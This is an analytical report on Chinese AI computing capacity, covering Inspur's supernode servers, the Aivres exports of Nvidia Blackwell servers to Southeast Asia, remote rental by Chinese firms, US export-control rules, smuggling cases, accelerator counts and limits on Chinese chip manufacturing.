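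No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of any of the three machines. The closest comparison in Li Shuiqing's article is a result from Inferact, a team that ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Google's TPU v7 accelerators and reached 709 tokens a second. Per chip, that is about 33 times the SD200 Ultra's single-user speed. The comparison is unfair to Inspur, partly because Inferact used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Inferact's figure may also add up several simultaneous requests, while the SD200 Ultra's figure is for one user, though the machine can serve more at a time. Still, with a gap this large, the comparison does not support the article's conclusion that Inspur's system puts Chinese computing power in the "first tier".

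### Making up for slower chips

Chinese accelerators are generally slower than Nvidia's best. Huawei's Atlas 950 supernode, on show in Shanghai, has 1,024 accelerators and a claimed total speed of 1 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. By that figure, each accelerator is about half as fast as Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's fastest chip.

Linking chips helps first by pooling their memory. The SD200 Ultra has about 64 gigabytes of accelerator memory per chip. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, so they would need at least 44 of these chips, and storing data about users' conversations would take more memory. Kimi's developers recommend at least 64 accelerators.

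Linked chips can also read the model in parallel. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or 104 gigabytes at one byte each. At an illustrative speed of 1 terabyte a second, one chip would take 104 milliseconds to read them. With the parameters spread evenly, 128 such chips would take about 0.8 milliseconds.

The SD200 Ultra actually takes 5.85 milliseconds per token, so on these assumptions reading the model accounts for only about a seventh of the time. Much of the rest probably goes on communication and waiting. Kimi K3 has 896 "experts", specialised parts of the network held on different chips, and the chips must exchange data more than 120 times for each token, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Li Shuiqing. That leaves less than 50 microseconds for each exchange and its calculations. Adding more chips reduces the reading time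 but not the number of exchanges.

Software can recover some of the lost time. Inspur merged many small operations into larger ones, so the chips spend less time starting tasks and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The company says this cut the number of operations to a tenth and more than tripled the speed. Inspur then had Kimi K3 itself write and test further improvements, and claims this added another 50%. People in the industry told Li Shuiqing that without such work, a typical supernode might run the model at only about 10 tokens a second.

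A project by the AI company iFlytek and Huawei shows the effort involved more clearly. Zhou and She reported that their Feixing No. 1 platform, launched in October 2023, at first trained models at about 30% of the efficiency of an Nvidia cluster of similar size. After engineers reworked the operations and the way the chips shared the training, it reached 84–93%, so much of the initial gap came from software. But each family of Chinese chips needs its own version of this work, and an Inspur representative told Zhou and She that chip makers, internet companies and telecom operators had not agreed on a common way to link GPUs. Server makers have to negotiate between these groups.

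Using more chips for the same work also takes more electricity and cooling, unless each chip uses proportionally less. It can also strain the power supply, because accelerators working in sync all draw more power at once. In August 2026 Inspur announced a capacitor unit to absorb these surges in supernode racks with an 800-volt supply, according to Cailianshe's *浪潮信息：成功开发高压直流瞬稳技术，突破AI超节点整机柜800V供电难题* (2026). Li Shuiqing's article doesn't give the SD200 Ultra's power consumption, so the cost of producing a token cannot be calculated.

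These costs may explain why customers buy smaller machines than the ones shown at trade fairs. Zhou and She found that most supernodes in use in China have fewer than 100 accelerators. Peng Li, the chief technology officer of the GPU designer MetaX, told them that 64 were enough for many current models and that more could waste money. This suggests that the original SD200 is closer than the Ultra to what customers want.

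### Ties to Chinese chip designers

Kunlunxin is one of many partners. Brokers say Inspur Information has links to more than 20 Chinese chip makers, CFi reported in November 2026. In August it was one of more than ten companies to sign a strategic cooperation agreement with Zhongcheng Hualong, which designs the HL200 accelerator, according to ifeng Tech's *中诚华隆发布HL200推理芯片及万卡集群* (2026). Agreements like this don't commit anyone to buying chips. The HL200's claimed speed is 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about half that of an H200.

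Inspur Computer, a separate company in the group, sells the CRS6000S, a rack with 64 AI chips of undisclosed make. The company's deputy general manager said the rack cuts the training time of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from months to weeks, according to Haiyou Rencai (2026), a Chinese social-media account. He didn't say which older equipment he was comparing it with.

The group also invests in chip designers. Its investment arm, Shandong Inspur Industrial Investment, says in its *2025 年信息公开报告* (2026) that it invests early in GPUs and storage-controller chips to prepare for the group's next products, but it doesn't name the companies. In November 2025 the arm's owners, both Inspur companies, raised its registered capital from 1.07 billion yuan to 1.17 billion. That could buy useful minority stakes in young companies, but it is less than 1% of Inspur Information's annual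 revenue, and a stake does not guarantee a supply of chips when factories are short of capacity.

Confirmed orders would be stronger evidence of a move to Chinese accelerators than any of these ties. So far the evidence is mainly brokers' statements about bulk deliveries of Chinese supernodes. According to the notes that CFi summarised, Inspur sells machines of its own design and also builds machines that large internet companies have designed. Alibaba, for instance, has its own supernode with its own accelerators. If most of the deliveries are customer-designed machines, the customers have chosen the chips, and Inspur could be shipping many Chinese accelerators while selling few of its own SD200s.

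## Trade records and market counts: the compute that reaches Chinese firms

Inspur also has a link, through Aivres, to much faster chips than Chinese buyers can lawfully import. Aivres, the California server maker of which Inspur reportedly owned a third in 2025, exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, The New York Times reported on 6 September 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200's. The exports averaged $2.9 billion a year, about an eighth of IEIT Systems' 2025 revenue.

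Aivres used to be part of the listed company IEIT Systems. In August 2023, five months after Washington blacklisted Inspur Group, IEIT's interim report still described its American business, now named Aivres, as wholly owned, according to Asia Times. The annual report published the following April no longer mentioned it. Aivres kept the same California offices and workforce after the name change, according to the Times investigation cited in Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). It is unclear who owns two-thirds of Aivres. Some Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall, a state-owned technology group that isn't on the Entity List, now controls it completely, but they cite no official announcement.

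The Times reporters examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. They also visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. The contracts and visits matter because shipping records are good evidence of a machine's sender, recipient and declared value, but poor evidence of who used it afterwards. Some of the companies that received the equipment provide cloud computing to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* (2026). Asia Times makes the broader claim that the servers as a whole serve Chinese customers, but a cloud company can have other customers too.

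### Remote use in Indonesia and Malaysia

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced one such sale to its user, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, which built them into 32 server racks and sold the racks to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat owned the chips, which stayed in Indonesia, and INF Tech used them over the internet.

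The Journal's other case was a plan for about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, costing about $2.5 billion. Aolani, a cloud company based in Singapore, was to own the machines and lease their computing power to ByteDance. By late November 2026, some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project because of new US rules, according to *Financial Times* sources cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

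Several secondary reports misreport this remote use as smuggling. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes the Indonesian chips as making "their way to China", and Asia Times writes that Aivres servers were diverted into the country. Prokerala makes the same mistake about the whole $5.6 billion. The difference matters for any estimate of China's computing power because a chip in Jakarta adds to what a Chinese company can do this year, but its owner or the US government can cut off the company's access.

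The ByteDance plan also gives a price for estimating how many chips Aivres exported. Its $2.5 billion for 36,000 chips works out to about $69,000 each, including a share of the rack, CPUs, memory and networking. At that price, $3 billion would buy roughly 43,000 Blackwell chips. This assumes that Aivres charged similar prices for similar equipment and that the declared values were accurate. At $45,000 a chip, the same money would have bought about 67,000. The number could also be higher because the Times total is a minimum.

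A Blackwell B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 43,000 of them would have a combined peak of about 97 EFLOPS. That is close to the 105 EFLOPS that Beijing's target implied for all AI computing in China in 2025, but only about a sixth of the capacity that IDC's growth forecast implied for the same year. By either measure, it is a lot of computing power for one server maker to have sent to the region. The share that Chinese companies rented is unknown.

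### The legal position

The Entity List applies to the companies it names, and BIS did not name Aivres when it listed six other Inspur companies in March 2025. The affiliates rule would extend a listing to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. Even if the rule returns, it may not cover Aivres, an American company in which Inspur reportedly owns only 33%.

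BIS's May 2026 guidance on licences for Chinese companies abroad applies according to where a company's ultimate parent is based. A one-third stake doesn't establish that Aivres has a Chinese parent, though it would have one if China Greatwall controls it. Even then, it is not obvious that the guidance would stop Nvidia's sale to Aivres, because export rules mainly govern goods leaving the United States and Nvidia can deliver to Aivres within California.

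The better argument against Aivres is that it may have been buying for Inspur, since US law forbids any company to buy restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted one. Its unchanged offices and staff support that suspicion, as does the Times finding that it kept serving Inspur's global business. In Aivres's favour, the known buyers were outside China and not blacklisted when they bought. To prove a violation, prosecutors would probably need a contract or payment linking particular purchases to Inspur. Inspur and Aivres did not answer the newspaper's questions. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the company doesn't support diversion and works with its partners to ensure sales comply with export controls.

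Lawyers considered INF Tech's arrangement to rent the chips completely legal, Tom's Hardware reported, because the rules covered the shipment of chips and not their use from abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. When Asia Times reported on the bill in September, it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

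BIS then closed much of the gap with its November rule on remote use. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so fewer than five full racks reach the rule's threshold, and INF Tech's 32 racks are nearly seven times over that level. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shop or social network shows its users. The exemption could cover part of ByteDance's business, but not the training of its large language models.

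The new rule does not settle whether earlier rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of existing data centres with Chinese customers. A cloud company that relied on its lawyers' advice in 2025 could therefore face a dispute over its earlier rentals and also have to apply for a licence.

Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres, according to four who spoke anonymously to the Times, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. BIS does not appear to have taken any public action against Aivres since. On 24 November it announced that it was adding seven other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, most of them connected to the cloud company Megaspeed. Aivres is not the only company of its kind. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026)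 found at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners.

Nvidia has done more than BIS to restrict the trade in practice. As recently as May 2026, it named Aivres among more than 20 companies starting full production of its next generation of servers. But *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by early November Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese use on its overseas cloud partners. Later that month, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. TechSpot's sources did not know how long this would last. A long halt could matter as much to Aivres as being blacklisted, because its known exports went to the same region.

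### Servers inside China

Some restricted machines appear to have entered China. The Times found that Maginfra, a state-backed Chinese company, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of them were priced like advanced AI equipment. If each held eight accelerators, as many such servers do, they contained about 12,000 accelerators in total.

Maginfra has no formal tie to Inspur, but its address is near Inspur's headquarters and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. *Liberty Times* reported that Chinese universities, including some that do defence research, sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. William George of ImportGenius, a trade-data company, told the newspaper that it was hard not to see a state-supported network for evading the controls. These connections are suggestive, but price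 is not enough to identify a chip, and it became a less reliable guide in 2026 because memory became much more expensive.

Serial numbers are better evidence. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte then checked the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai and found that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). Unlike in INF Tech's case, the hardware was physically imported, but Gigabyte made the servers, not Aivres.

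Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that its Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company, a description that fits Aivres. Customs data can establish that the machines reached Malaysia but not that they stayed there. The US government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). When BIS later listed the company, it cited only a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)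 notes that BIS did not allege that any diversion had happened.

Searches of public records have found only small amounts of smuggling. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also searched six and a half months of Chinese procurement contracts and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The purchases were often hidden in large orders for many products, so the searches probably missed others.

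US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, nearly 190 times the value of the shipments C4ADS found. He has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reported. A Chinese national faces charges over another 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported, though he maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. There is still no reliable estimate of how much has been smuggled in total.

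### Counting accelerators

IDC has the most useful count of lawful sales. According to its figures, which Reuters published in 2026, Chinese customers received about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million of them (55%), Chinese designers about 1.65 million (41%), and AMD most of the rest. Huawei supplied roughly half of the Chinese designers' cards.

Card counts don't reflect differences in chip speed. For much of the period since late 2023, the best AI chip Nvidia could sell in China was the H20, whose TPP is less than a sixth of the H200's. The Chinese HL200's claimed TPP is more than three times the H20's. Chinese designers may therefore have supplied more than 41% of the computing power sold in 2025, measured by arithmetic speed alone. But the H20's memory and software could make it the better choice for many customers.

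The Chinese disadvantage is much clearer against Nvidia's best machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 rivals the performance of Nvidia's competing system but needs five times as many chips and far more energy, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The machines that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Indonesia are the faster Nvidia kind, and IDC's count of sales in China excludes them. The count probably also misses smuggled chips.

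The research group Epoch AI counts computing power instead of cards, which avoids treating all chips as equal. In 2025 it attributed about 75% of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. But the database covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Epoch assigned machines to the country where they were located, so a Malaysian data centre working entirely for ByteDance would not have counted as Chinese.

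There is no full-year count for 2026 yet. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter would amount to about 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. Their combined peak of about 79 EFLOPS is less than the estimate for the Blackwell machines that Aivres exported over 23 months. ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

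### What limits Chinese chip output

Beijing let companies buy the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026). The government wants companies to use Chinese chips, so it would have had little reason to allow these purchases if Chinese designers could supply enough good ones. TechSpot also reports that leading Chinese AI developers still rely heavily on Nvidia, most of all for the early stages of training.

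One limit is manufacturing. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and export controls keep the most advanced printing machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, uses older machines that need several passes to print the finest layers. Each pass takes machine time and can introduce defects. In a simple model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. For a chip of 7 square centimetres, about half would work with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and about a quarter with 0.2. These figures are illustrative, and designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but defects still ruin a larger share of large accelerators than of the small chips in phones.

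The other main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and the US government has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has been trying to produce its own, but until it can do so in volume, extra processor factories may not help much. If each accelerator needs eight stacks, for instance, a million processors and 4 million stacks make only 500,000 accelerators.

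Some of the Chinese accelerators sold in 2025 also depended on foreign parts. Bloomberg reported that year that the research firm TechInsights had found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei can use up a stock of such parts but can't easily replace it, and BIS's November 2026 rule makes replacing it even harder. Factories outside China must presume that an advanced processor ordered by an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption.
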